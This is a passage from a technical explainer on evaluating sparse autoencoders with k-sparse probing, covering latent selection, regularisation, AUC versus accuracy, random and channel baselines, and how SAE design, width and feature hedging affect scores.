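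They also tried selecting latents by meaning. For three tasks, they had one language model describe the top eight latents and another, OpenAI's o1, rank the descriptions by relevance. They then tested the probes on altered texts, such as French translations for the "living room" task. Keeping only the most relevant latent instead of all eight raised the AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. The third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, seemed to need all eight. The gains are modest, and the method relies on the automatic descriptions being right.

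### Fitting the weights

Once the latents are fixed, the logistic regression classifier needs a penalty on its weights. Without one, the weights would grow without limit when the classes separate perfectly. With A and B in the example, multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten leaves every decision the same but makes the probabilities more extreme, which lowers the loss.

For their SAE probes, Kantamneni and colleagues use an L1 penalty, which amounts to minimising

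$$-\sum_{j}\big[\,y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\big] \;+\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i \in I} |w_i|$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability for text $j$ and $I$ is the set of selected latents. A small $C$ means a heavy penalty. The L1 penalty can push weights to exactly zero, so a probe with 128 latents may end up using far fewer, which helps when the mean difference has let in some useless ones. (Their dense probes use an L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights, which shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them zero.)

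The scale of a latent's activations also affects the fit. A latent whose activations are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect on the probability, so its penalty is ten times larger. Unless someone rescales the columns, both the selection and the fit favour latents with large activations.

To set $C$, they try ten values between $10^{5}$ and $10^{-5}$ and keep the one with the highest AUC on validation texts. Chanin describes sae-probes as using cross-validation, in which different subsets of the training texts serve in turn as the validation set. The original study does this only for training sets of 4 to 128 texts. It uses six subsets for 13 to 128 texts and holds out pairs of texts for 4 to 12. Above 128 texts, it uses a single split, with 80% for fitting and 20% for validation. At the standard size of 1,024 texts, $C$ is therefore chosen by the AUC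 on about 205 texts.

SAEBench's original version is simpler. Karvonen and colleagues mention a logistic regression but no search over penalties. Chanin argues that searching over penalties makes sae-probes less sensitive to the probe's settings, and attributes the metric's reliability to this search and the larger number of tasks.

At k = 1, the search can't explain much about AUC, which depends only on how the probe orders the texts. With one latent, every positive weight gives the same order, so the penalty can't change the AUC unless it shrinks the weight to zero. An implementer who needs only the one-latent AUC can skip the classifier and compute it from the latent's values, flipping the sign if $\Delta$ is negative. The penalty can still affect accuracy by shifting the cut-off between yes and no.

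### Accuracy, AUC and F1

The two versions of the benchmark also report different scores. SAEBench's original probing score is accuracy, the share of test texts that the probe classifies correctly. The sae-probes version reports accuracy, AUC and F1. Latent A alone shows how they differ:

- Accuracy is 7/8, or 0.875.
- AUC compares every French text with every other text, which makes 16 pairs. The first three French texts come out ahead in all 12 of their pairs. The fourth ties with three texts, for half a point each, and loses to the one with 0.2. The total is 13.5 out of 16, or 0.84.
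- F1 is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of positives the probe finds, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of positives it misses. Here that is 6/7, or 0.86.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose AUC because it averages over all possible cut-offs, while accuracy and F1 depend on where the probe puts its cut-off. AUC also behaves better when one class is rare. If 20% of the texts are positive, a probe that labels every text negative has an accuracy of 0.80 but an AUC of 0.5 and an F1 of 0. One of their experiments varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, which would have made accuracies very hard to compare.

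Accuracy has the advantage of measuring actual decisions. A latent can rank texts well and still classify them poorly if its best cut-off differs between the training and test texts, and AUC would not show this. An AUC of 0.85 from one version and an accuracy of 0.85 from the other are different quantities and shouldn't go in the same column of a table.

SAEBench also uses F1 in its separate metric for feature absorption, where an added latent counts as part of a split concept if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. In the example, adding B to A raises F1 from 0.86 to 1, so B would count. If the selection rule ranked C second, F1 would stay at 0.86 at k = 2, and B would be added only at k = 3.

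### How many latents to allow

The original version of SAEBench uses k = 1, 2 and 5. The documentation example for the *SAE Probes Benchmark* uses 1 and 16. In the study behind that benchmark, Kantamneni and colleagues used k = 16 for probes that a person could still interpret and that might overfit less, and k = 128 for the best performance. A k of 128 is too large for judging a dictionary, because the probe can combine latents that each capture only part of a concept.

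No value of k stands out as the natural choice. Kantamneni and colleagues plotted AUC for k from 1 to 512, and on almost every task it kept rising across the whole range. A few tasks had a sharp jump at some k, but most curves were fairly smooth. They also acknowledge that they chose k and the SAEs by looking at test scores, which is a small leak. They based the choice on trends across many tasks, so the effect on any single result is probably slight.

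Adding a few latents raises accuracy much more in SAEBench's original version of the benchmark than in the sae-probes version. Chanin ran both versions on four public SAEs trained on three language models. Going from one latent to five raised the average accuracy by 8.7 to 13.0 percentage points in the original version and by 3.4 to 4.3 points in sae-probes.

The jump may be larger because SAEs split the concepts in SAEBench's tasks across several latents. It may also be larger because the mean difference often ranks a mediocre latent first and a better one among the next four, which would be a flaw in the test rather than a property of the SAE. The average accuracies are consistent with both explanations, but the shortlist method could distinguish them. If the best one-latent probe among the top 128 latents does nearly as well as the five-latent probe, the SAE had a good latent that the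 mean difference didn't rank first.

A score at k = 1 is the easiest to interpret but the most sensitive to a poor choice of latent. Reporting scores at k = 1, 2 and 5 takes almost no extra work and shows whether a low score at 1 rises quickly as k increases, though the ranking of SAEs can change with k.

### Running time

Most of the compute goes to running the language model and the SAE's encoder, because selection needs only two averages per latent and a sort, and the classifier has only k weights. SAEBench's original version fits 105 small classifiers per SAE (35 tasks at three values of k). sae-probes, which searches over $C$, fits 2,260 with two values of k, not counting any final refits.

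The original version would take a little over 10 hours to evaluate 200 SAEs, and the sae-probes version about 17, based on the speeds the *SAE Bench* documentation gives for an RTX 3090 graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Running every evaluation in the suite takes about 115 minutes per SAE, or 16 days for 200. Saving the language model's activations for reuse can take up to 100 GB of disk space across the suite, but users without that much space can turn off saving and recompute them each time.

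## Reference points for reading a score

The 16k-wide Gemma Scope SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has an average one-latent accuracy of 0.756 on SAEBench's original tasks and 0.763 on sae-probes, according to Chanin. To judge whether these scores are good, a researcher needs to know how well a useless latent and the best available classifier would do on the same texts.

### Chance and class balance

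The lowest reference point is a classifier that predicts the larger class for every text. Its accuracy is that class's share of the test set, which is 0.50 when the classes are equal in size and 0.80 when 20% of the texts are positive. In the second case, a latent with an accuracy of 0.76 does worse than this classifier.

SAEBench seems to draw equal numbers of positive and negative texts, although Karvonen and colleagues say only that they keep the share of positives at 0.2 or more, which would allow either end of that range. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) ran SAEBench's probing test on many deliberately handicapped SAEs, one of which collapsed in training. It reconstructed activations no better than their average would, and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.500 at k = 1 and k = 5 on all three seeds. A probe on dead latents can use only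 its bias, so it gives every text the same answer, and that answer is right exactly half the time only if the two classes are the same size. If they are, the accuracy of 0.756 is about halfway between chance and perfection.

For accuracy from sae-probes, the equivalent floor is the larger class's share of each test set, averaged over the test sets. For AUC, the floor is always 0.5.

### Baselines with the same k

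Chance is too low a baseline because the test picks the best of many units. A fairer baseline applies the same selection rule and classifier to units not trained to be interpretable.

The simplest such units are the residual stream's own coordinates, or channels. Karvonen and colleagues report that probing them directly scores 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and that all their SAEs do significantly better. They don't give k for this figure, but their main analysis uses k = 1, so 0.65 is probably the score of the best single channel. The Gemma Scope SAE's score is 0.256 above 0.50 but only 0.106 above 0.65.

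It may seem odd that one coordinate gets even 0.65, since nothing ties a concept to a coordinate. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the pooled activations of the positive and negative texts form two round clouds, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction, and their centres are $\delta$ apart. A cut-off along a direction whose cosine with the line between the centres is $c$ then classifies a share

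$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

of the texts correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 8\sigma$, a probe along the line itself ($c = 1$) makes almost no mistakes. If that line points in a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, the coordinate closest to it has a cosine of only about 0.076, but a cut-off on that coordinate still gets about 62% of the texts right.

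Searching more directions helps only a little. The best of 73,728 random directions, 32 times as many, has a cosine of about 0.093 and scores about 65%. Real activations don't form round clouds, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that a unit can score well above chance while having very little to do with the concept.

Principal components are a stronger baseline because they are fitted to the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Karvonen and colleagues fitted it to 200 million activations and treated each component as a latent. This dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly but isn't sparse, since nearly every component is nonzero on every token. Comparing it with an SAE helps show what sparsity and the extra latents add beyond well-chosen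 directions.

The SAEs' lead over PCA grows substantially as k goes from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents. Ranking latents by mean difference may also often put a mediocre one first, which would hurt a one-latent score most. In either case, it is harder to show that an SAE beats a simple baseline at k = 1 than at k = 5.

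Neurons in the model's MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) would be another natural comparison, since k-sparse probing was first used on them. SAEBench compares SAEs with MLP neurons only on automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a unit and then predicts where it fires. A probing score for the neurons would be easy to add but harder to interpret than the channel score. A layer's neurons hold what that layer computes, while the residual stream also holds the output of every earlier layer, so a concept could be missing from the neurons because an earlier layer had already computed it.

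### An autoencoder with random weights

Channels and principal components differ from SAE latents in number and in how often they are active. Chanin removes both differences by using an SAE with random weights as a control. It has 16,384 latents, the same number as the trained Gemma Scope SAE, and they all share one threshold. Chanin tunes this threshold on 20,000 tokens to give an L0 of 124.5, compared with 124.7 for the trained SAE. Without this tuning, a difference in scores could come from a difference in how many latents fire.

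At k = 5, the random SAE has an accuracy of 0.744 on the original tasks, and the trained SAE has 0.858. On sae-probes, the accuracies are 0.745 and 0.881. Each figure is an average of three runs, which differ by at most 0.008, so variation between runs doesn't explain the gaps. But on the original tasks, the random SAE gets 68% of the trained SAE's accuracy above chance (0.244 out of 0.358). Chanin warns that a casual user could mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

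These four scores should be compared only with each other. To save compute, Chanin ran the original test on three of its eight default datasets (there are eight because SAEBench's software counts some of the five sources more than once). On sae-probes, the trained SAE's 0.881 is well above the 0.806 that Chanin reports for the same SAE and k elsewhere in the paper, without explaining the difference. If 0.806 were used instead, the trained SAE's lead over the random SAE's 0.745 would fall from 0.136 to 0.061, so a researcher who needs a floor for sae-probes should measure it.

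The random SAE does well because its input is informative. Each latent is a thresholded, randomly weighted sum of the entries of a language model activation, from which many concepts are already easy to read. The random SAE's score of 0.744 therefore mostly reflects Gemma-2-2B and the tasks, and training the SAE raised the score by 0.114.

### Do random baselines match trained SAEs?

Korznikov and colleagues seem to contradict this. They conclude that SAEs with random components match fully trained ones on several standard metrics, including sparse probing. Their headline sparse probing scores are 0.69 for SAEs with random components and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

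They built three kinds of baseline. One fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains the encoder around them. A looser version, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine with the random starting point at 0.8 or more. The remaining baseline fixes the encoder directions at random values and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds are:

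| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy, k = 1 | Accuracy, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 |

(Explained variance measures reconstruction: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always giving the average activation.)

The headline score of 0.69 is for the frozen-decoder baseline at k = 1. A sparse probe uses only the encoder's output, so Chanin could shuffle a trained SAE's decoder without changing its probing score. The encoder in this baseline is fully trained. Its decoder is not entirely arbitrary either, because Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When the directions are drawn uniformly from the sphere, the score falls to 0.669.

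The frozen encoder is much closer to Chanin's control, since random directions determine what each latent responds to in both. At k = 5 it scores 0.118 below the fully trained SAE, and Chanin's random SAE scores 0.114 below the trained one. The two comparisons use different tasks and SAEs, so the near-identical gaps are partly luck. But the frozen encoder's deficit at k = 5 remains comparable to Chanin's across the two Gemma layers, the Llama layer and two SAE designs (BatchTopK and JumpReLU), ranging from 0.076 to 0.118.

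The two papers report similar results but describe them differently. Korznikov and colleagues call the frozen encoder competitive, while Chanin considers sparse probing to have passed a test because the random SAE scores lower.

The scale accounts for part of this. Korznikov and colleagues express gaps as percentages of the raw score, and at k = 5 the best frozen variant in each setting trails the trained SAE by 3.0% to 7.9%. But raw scores include the 0.5 expected from guessing, which makes the percentage gaps smaller. In the table, the frozen encoder has 86% of the trained SAE's raw accuracy at k = 5 but 66% of its accuracy above chance. The frozen decoder has 94% and 85%, so it stays close to the trained SAE on either scale.

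In one-sided tests on the k = 1 scores, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons, including 11 of the 12 with a frozen encoder. Small samples account for some of the nine non-significant results. The trained SAEs' scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of around 0.03, and a test with three seeds can easily miss a real gap of that size. The fully trained SAE also had the highest average score in every setting at both values of k, though once by only 0.002.

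However, I don't think probing accuracy depends only on how freely training can shape the encoder. On the Llama layer, the BatchTopK SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.798 at k = 5, slightly above the frozen decoder's 0.779. On layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen decoder scored lower than the frozen one at both values of k, despite much better reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high baselines to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with a concept by chance. The round-cloud calculation and a comparison with the channel baseline both suggest that size matters less than this implies. The best of the frozen encoder's 73,728 latents scores 0.638, about the same as the 0.65 from only 2,304 channels. Both baselines use an activation from which the concept is easy to read.

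They also calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen direction reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given concept is below $10^{-315}$. This is a good argument that such an SAE has not found the concept's true direction. It matters less for probing, because a cosine of 0.09 can be enough to beat chance. One JumpReLU SAE with a frozen encoder had an explained variance of about zero and still scored 0.720 at k = 5.

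An untrained dictionary can also be built from the language model's weights instead of random ones. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, build one for Gemma 3-4B by grouping tokens whose rows in the embedding matrix (the model's table of starting vectors for tokens) share a pattern of plus and minus signs. This yields 480,798 concepts, and the signs separate a concept's own tokens from random ones with an AUC of 0.999. That AUC isn't comparable to a k-sparse probing score, because a typical concept uses 41 dimensions and the test uses single tokens instead of labelled texts. But such a dictionary should be a harder baseline to beat than random weights, because the language model's training shaped the embedding matrix.

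### Autoencoders on an untrained language model

Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained 16k-wide TopK SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, a small open model, and on the same layer of a copy with the model's initial random weights. They trained each set of SAEs on 100 million tokens.

The SAEs from the trained model did significantly better at sparse probing than those from the random model, which scored close to, or below, a direct probe of residual-stream values. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the random model's SAEs had not captured meaningful abstract features. This is reassuring about the metric, since an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing does not score well.

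The dense probe results are more surprising, with 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Chance is 50%, so an untrained network accounts for 34 of the 44 percentage points above chance. This is probably because an untrained transformer still gives each token its own random vector, which the residual stream carries forward. Averaging these vectors over a text produces a scrambled word count, and word counts are very useful for distinguishing French from German or sports news from business news.

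High dense-probe accuracy on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the concept in any deep sense. The dense-probe ceiling also depends on the model, so a one-latent score of 0.76 would be more impressive on the random Pythia-1B, where the dense probe gets 0.84, than on the trained one, where it gets 0.94.

### The dense probe as a ceiling

A dense probe is a useful upper reference point if it uses the same texts, pooling and score as the sparse probe. The SAEBench paper does not report dense-probe accuracy for Gemma-2-2B, the model used for most of its results, so users have to run that probe themselves. The probe needs only the activations the benchmark has already saved.

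A probe on all the latents is a possible substitute. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports an average of 93.69% for such a probe on SAEBench's eight datasets, using a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. A fine-tuned version of that SAE gets 93.71%, and the two differ by at most 0.3 percentage points on any dataset. Because the probe can combine latents that each capture only part of a concept, its score reflects how much information survives the encoder and is very little evidence of whether the dictionary is well organised.

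Neither number is a strict maximum. An SAE applies its threshold to each token before pooling, so a latent can detect a single informative word in a way that a weighted sum of the averaged activation can't. A sparse probe can therefore beat a dense one on some tasks, even if it usually doesn't.

### Reporting a position between floor and ceiling

With a floor and a ceiling, a score becomes a position:

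$$\text{position} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A value of 0 means the sparse probe does no better than the baseline, and 1 means it does as well as the dense probe. Karvonen and colleagues use a similar formula for another SAEBench metric, but they report sparse probing as plain accuracy. That other metric measures how well deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier.

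Below, the Gemma Scope SAE's score of 0.756 at k = 1 is measured against three different floors. The results are only illustrative, because the ceiling of 0.94 comes from Pythia-1B, as there is no published figure for Gemma-2-2B, and the frozen encoder comes from a wider SAE.

| Floor | Value | Position of 0.756 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 58% |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.638 | 39% |
| Residual-stream channel | 0.65 | 37% |

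The choice of floor matters more than the exact ceiling. Raising the ceiling to 0.97 lowers the top figure to 54% and the bottom one to 33%. Chance is the right floor for measuring how much of the readable information one latent captures. A random SAE with the same width and L0 is a better floor for measuring what SAE training achieved, and Chanin's version takes little compute because it needs no training beyond setting a threshold. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new design, which is more thorough but takes about 12 hours per SAE on a data-centre graphics card.

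Rescaling doesn't change how SAEs rank if they share a floor and a ceiling, and it doesn't reduce noise. With a floor of 0.65 and a ceiling of 0.94, an accuracy difference of 0.01 becomes 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, which can make a trivial gap look important.

When averaging across tasks, it is safer to average the scores, floors and ceilings first and then compute the position. Suppose that one task has a floor of 0.60, a ceiling of 1.00 and a score of 0.80, which is a position of 50%. A second task has the same floor, but the dense probe sets a ceiling of only 0.62 and the latent scores 0.65, which is a position of 250%. Averaging the two positions gives a meaningless 150%. Averaging the scores, floors and ceilings first gives 0.725, 0.60 and 0.81, and a more sensible position of 60%. The raw numbers belong in the report alongside the percentage, since a reader who prefers a different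 floor needs them to recalculate the position.

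## Scores across architectures, widths and sparsity levels

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs to compare designs on equal terms. The suite covers all seven designs at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k, with target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They trained the SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each SAE got the same 500 million tokens, in the same order, from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

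Only the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs in this suite let a researcher set L0 directly. For the others, the researcher adjusts a sparsity penalty and measures the resulting L0, which was around 1,000 in some cases. Many SAEBench scores depend on sparsity, so a design can look better just because its SAEs ended up with a different L0. Comparing designs over a range of L0 is therefore safer than comparing them at a single value, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering at least 20 to 200 when testing a new design.

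### Which designs score highest

The one-latent scores in this suite fall within a narrow range, and Karvonen and colleagues say they are little help in telling designs, widths or sparsity levels apart. Among the 65k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, they report that Matryoshka SAEs score best when L0 is between 40 and 200, roughly the range researchers normally use, but that the highest scores overall come from ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200. This is surprising because ReLU is the oldest design and does worse than all the others on reconstruction and feature absorption.

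Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four of the designs again, using the same training code and the same probing test but a different collection of web text. These are the one-latent accuracies of their SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B after 500 million tokens:

| Design | 16k, L0 near 80 | 16k, L0 near 160 | 65k, L0 near 80 | 65k, L0 near 160 |
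|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.776 | 0.808 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.753 |
| BatchTopK | 0.765 | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| JumpReLU | 0.748 | 0.729 | 0.718 | 0.709 |

(The match in L0 is loose for the two 65k ReLU SAEs, which have values of 107 and 220.)

Each figure comes from a single SAE. Scores varied by around 0.03 between seeds in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, so a gap of that size between two cells means little. A pattern that holds across the table is better evidence. Matryoshka scores 0.03 to 0.08 higher than both BatchTopK and JumpReLU in every column. It also scores higher in 14 of the 16 equivalent comparisons among SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million or 50 million tokens. Its advantage over these two designs is fairly convincing, at least on SAEBench's 35 tasks.

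The ReLU scores are harder to explain. ReLU matches or beats Matryoshka in three of the four columns, and a 65k ReLU SAE with an L0 of 378 has the highest score of any fully trained SAE in the study, 0.819. These results reproduce the SAEBench result for ReLU on different training text. But on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs generally got better probe scores than ReLU SAEs.

The studies use different language models and tasks, but the disagreement may come from how they choose the latent. Gao and colleagues tried every latent, while SAEBench's mean-difference rule favours latents with large activations, even unreliable ones. The L1 penalty reduces activations, so a ReLU SAE may have fewer strong but unreliable latents for the rule to select by mistake. BatchTopK and JumpReLU don't penalise activation size. If this explains the disagreement, ReLU's advantage should shrink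 when researchers score each SAE by its best single latent.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE architecture affects probing scores on their 113 tasks. They used the 16k SAEs for Gemma-2-2B from the SAEBench suite and ordered the eight designs by publication date, from October 2023 to December 2024. They count eight because they treat the original ReLU SAE and an updated version as separate designs. They averaged each SAE's AUC over all tasks and, for each design, kept the L0 with the best average. With 16 latents per probe, newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant, and scores varied far more between tasks than between designs. They found hints of a similar trend when they trained the probes on little data, unbalanced classes or partly wrong labels.

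This test could easily miss a real difference between two particular designs. Publication date is a poor proxy for how an SAE works, and a probe with 16 latents can compensate when the SAE has split a concept in two. Keeping the best L0 for each design also favors designs whose scores vary more with L0. The result still helps limit the plausible size of the effect, because if two years of new designs had made single concepts much easier to read from a few latents, some sign of it should have appeared across 113 tasks.

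### What happens as the dictionary gets wider

Width has a small effect on probing scores, and studies disagree about its direction. Karvonen and colleagues write that most designs get worse with width on concept detection, which includes sparse probing and feature absorption. However, the specific declines they describe are in absorption, and they say that sparse probing hardly distinguishes between widths.

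They also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k to 1 million latents, on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. As width increased, reconstruction improved but absorption got worse. They do not report a consistent trend with width for sparse probing.

Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Averaged over tasks, sparsity levels and probe sizes, narrower SAEs did slightly better, but the slope was close to zero. Gao and colleagues, however, found that more latents generally improved the probe score on GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues' method favours wide dictionaries because it tries every latent, so a wider dictionary has more chances of containing one that scores well. It also uses pre-activations, which hide some of the cases where absorption stops a latent from firing.

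Width had no consistent effect on the scores of the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained. After 500 million tokens, increasing the width from 16k to 65k lowered the score in five of six matched pairs of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and the average change over all six was a drop of 0.021. After 5 million tokens, the same increase in width raised the average by 0.007. For ReLU SAEs, the average over six penalty settings barely changed, from 0.803 to 0.805. Because there was only one SAE per setting, these differences are not clear evidence of a width effect.

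Most of these comparisons also use the same amount of training data for wide and narrow SAEs. At an L0 of 80, a latent in a 4k SAE fires on an average of 9.8 million of the 500 million training tokens, compared with about 610,000 for a latent in a 65k SAE. A wide SAE could therefore score lower because its latents have had less training. This is probably not the main reason, since training on a hundred times more data changes the probing scores only slightly.

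The clearest gain from width comes from a new design. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, introduce BeFOND, an SAE without an encoder. Instead of computing each latent in one pass, BeFOND starts with a guess about how likely each latent is to be active and revises it repeatedly, ten times in these tests. Leaving aside terms that set each latent's baseline, and assuming equal noise in every coordinate, the evidence for latent $i$ at each step is

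$$d_i \cdot x \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, r_j$$

where $x$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the latent's direction and $r_j$ is the current probability that latent $j$ is active. The second term subtracts what the other latents already account for.

Suppose the directions for "hospital" and "nurse" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the activation is exactly the hospital direction. Its component along the nurse direction is 0.6, even though the text doesn't mention a nurse. Once the hospital latent has a probability close to 1, the second term removes that 0.6. In an ordinary SAE, a higher threshold for "nurse" could filter out the 0.6, but it would also filter out weak but genuine mentions of nurses.

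BeFOND also changes how the SAE learns rare concepts. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how frequently the latent is active, so a concept that appears on one token in 10,000 gets average updates a thousand times smaller than one that appears on one token in ten. BeFOND's learning rule divides each update by an estimate of that frequency. This should matter most in wide dictionaries, where many of the additional latents have to represent rare concepts.

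On the 113 tasks of sae-probes, BeFOND's one-latent accuracy rose from 0.771 at a width of 16k to 0.789 at 524k. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs gained only about 0.006 each over the same range, with Matryoshka reaching 0.774 at 524k. Vafaii and colleagues trained three seeds of BeFOND and five of each baseline, and at 524k the standard deviation between seeds was 0.002 for both BeFOND and Matryoshka. BeFOND's lead of 0.015 over Matryoshka is much too large to be seed variation. However, the designs were closer together with five latents, and their order by AUC and F1 changed with width. BeFOND also needs more computation because it runs its inference steps separately for every token.

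### Why both wide and narrow dictionaries can lose accuracy

A simple formula shows how changes in width affect a one-latent score. Let $R$ be the share of positive texts that the probe accepts and $F$ the share of negative texts that it accepts by mistake. If the classes are the same size, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + R - F}{2}$$

Feature splitting lowers $R$. Suppose a 16k SAE has a latent for French that detects 90% of French texts and nothing else, which gives an accuracy of 0.95. In a 65k SAE, the same concept might be split between a latent for French political speech, which detects 50% of the texts, and one for everyday French, which detects a different 40%. The better of the two latents has an accuracy of 0.75. A probe that uses both has an accuracy of 0.95, so a loss from splitting largely disappears when k goes from 1 to 2.

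Absorption also lowers $R$, but extra latents recover less of the loss. Suppose the wider SAE keeps its general French latent, but ten narrow latents each fire in its place on a different 1% of French texts. The general latent now detects 80% of French texts, for an accuracy of 0.90. Adding four narrow latents raises $R$ by four percentage points, so a five-latent probe scores 0.92. The probe would need all ten narrow latents to get back to 0.95. Comparing the effect of width at k = 1, 2 and 5 can therefore help show which of the two problems is responsible.

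SAEBench's absorption metric, which uses the first letters of words, does not predict the probing scores of the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained. Among the fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the 65k ReLU SAE has the highest probing score, 0.819, but an absorption rate of 44%. The lowest score, 0.704, belongs to a 16k BatchTopK SAE with an absorption rate of 2.5%. Matryoshka SAEs lost about as much accuracy as the others when width increased from 16k to 65k, even though they had almost no absorption at either width.

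Absorption can't explain the ranking of designs in this data, though it may still be a cause of low probing scores in general. The first-letter test uses individual words, while mean pooling in SAEBench's probing test hides many missed tokens. The tests also cover different concepts, so an SAE that absorbs "starts with S" into a latent for "short" may still have a good latent for French.

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes hedging, where an SAE with too few latents mixes related concepts together, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging*. Hedging happens when one concept has a latent, a related concept has none, and the SAE can lower its reconstruction error by adding some of the second concept to the first one's latent.

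The simplest example has one latent and two concepts represented by perpendicular unit vectors. The broad concept is present in 25% of cases, and the narrow one appears in 20% of those and never without the broad one. Ideally, the latent would point exactly along the broad concept, but in the trained SAE it also had a component along the narrow concept, about a quarter as large as its component along the broad one.

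A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Let the latent point at an angle $\theta$ from the broad concept towards the narrow one, and ignore the biases and the sparsity penalty. When the broad concept is present, the average squared error is

$$1.2 - 0.8\cos^2\theta - 0.2(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

The error is 0.20 at $\theta = 0$, where the latent represents only the broad concept. It reaches its minimum of 0.153 at about 13 degrees, where the latent contains 24% as much of the narrow concept as of the broad one. The reconstruction term of the loss causes this mixing, so it occurs even without a sparsity penalty. When the narrow concept never appears alone, a stronger penalty doesn't prevent the mixing, because the mixing doesn't make the latent fire on any additional tokens.

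A probe can tolerate this kind of mixing because the latent still fires only when the broad concept is present. Mixing is riskier when two concepts often occur together but can also occur separately, as medicine and insurance might. If the mixing were as strong as in the calculation, a medicine latent would fire at 0.97 on medical tokens and at 0.23 on tokens only about insurance. A cut-off applied to each token could separate the two. But hedging can raise $F$, because after mean pooling a text with insurance on half of its tokens would have the same value as one with medicine on 12% of its tokens.

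To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of missing concepts, they should lose those parts once the concepts have their own latents. They scored hedging as how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus how far they moved along random directions. In a separate example with an SAE of width 8k, they added only one latent, which came to represent CSS scripts in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking such scripts.

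In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below but still present at 65,536. SAEBench's narrowest SAEs are therefore in the range where hedging is severe, while its widest are more prone to splitting and absorption. If widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens splitting and absorption, the probing score may hardly change. That would fit the flat width results, though nobody has measured how much each problem contributes to them.

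Hedging might also help explain the good scores of ReLU SAEs. Chanin and colleagues found less hedging in SAEs with an L1 penalty than in BatchTopK SAEs. They suggest that the penalty discourages mixing when related concepts can occur separately, because the mixed latent would then fire on more tokens. Unlike an explanation based on the selection rule, this would mean that individual ReLU latents are cleaner, in that they mix related concepts less.

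The nested training of Matryoshka SAEs reduces absorption, but it makes each early group of latents behave like a very narrow SAE, which is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried reducing the loss weight on these early groups in SAEs with 32,768 latents and five nested groups, the smallest with 128 latents. They multiplied the weight by a constant factor for each step down in size, so a factor of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE and a factor of 0 gives an ordinary SAE. Over ten seeds per setting, a factor of around 0.75 gave better sparse probing scores than 0 or 1, which suggests that hedging somewhat lowers the accuracy of standard Matryoshka SAEs.

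### How many latents should be active

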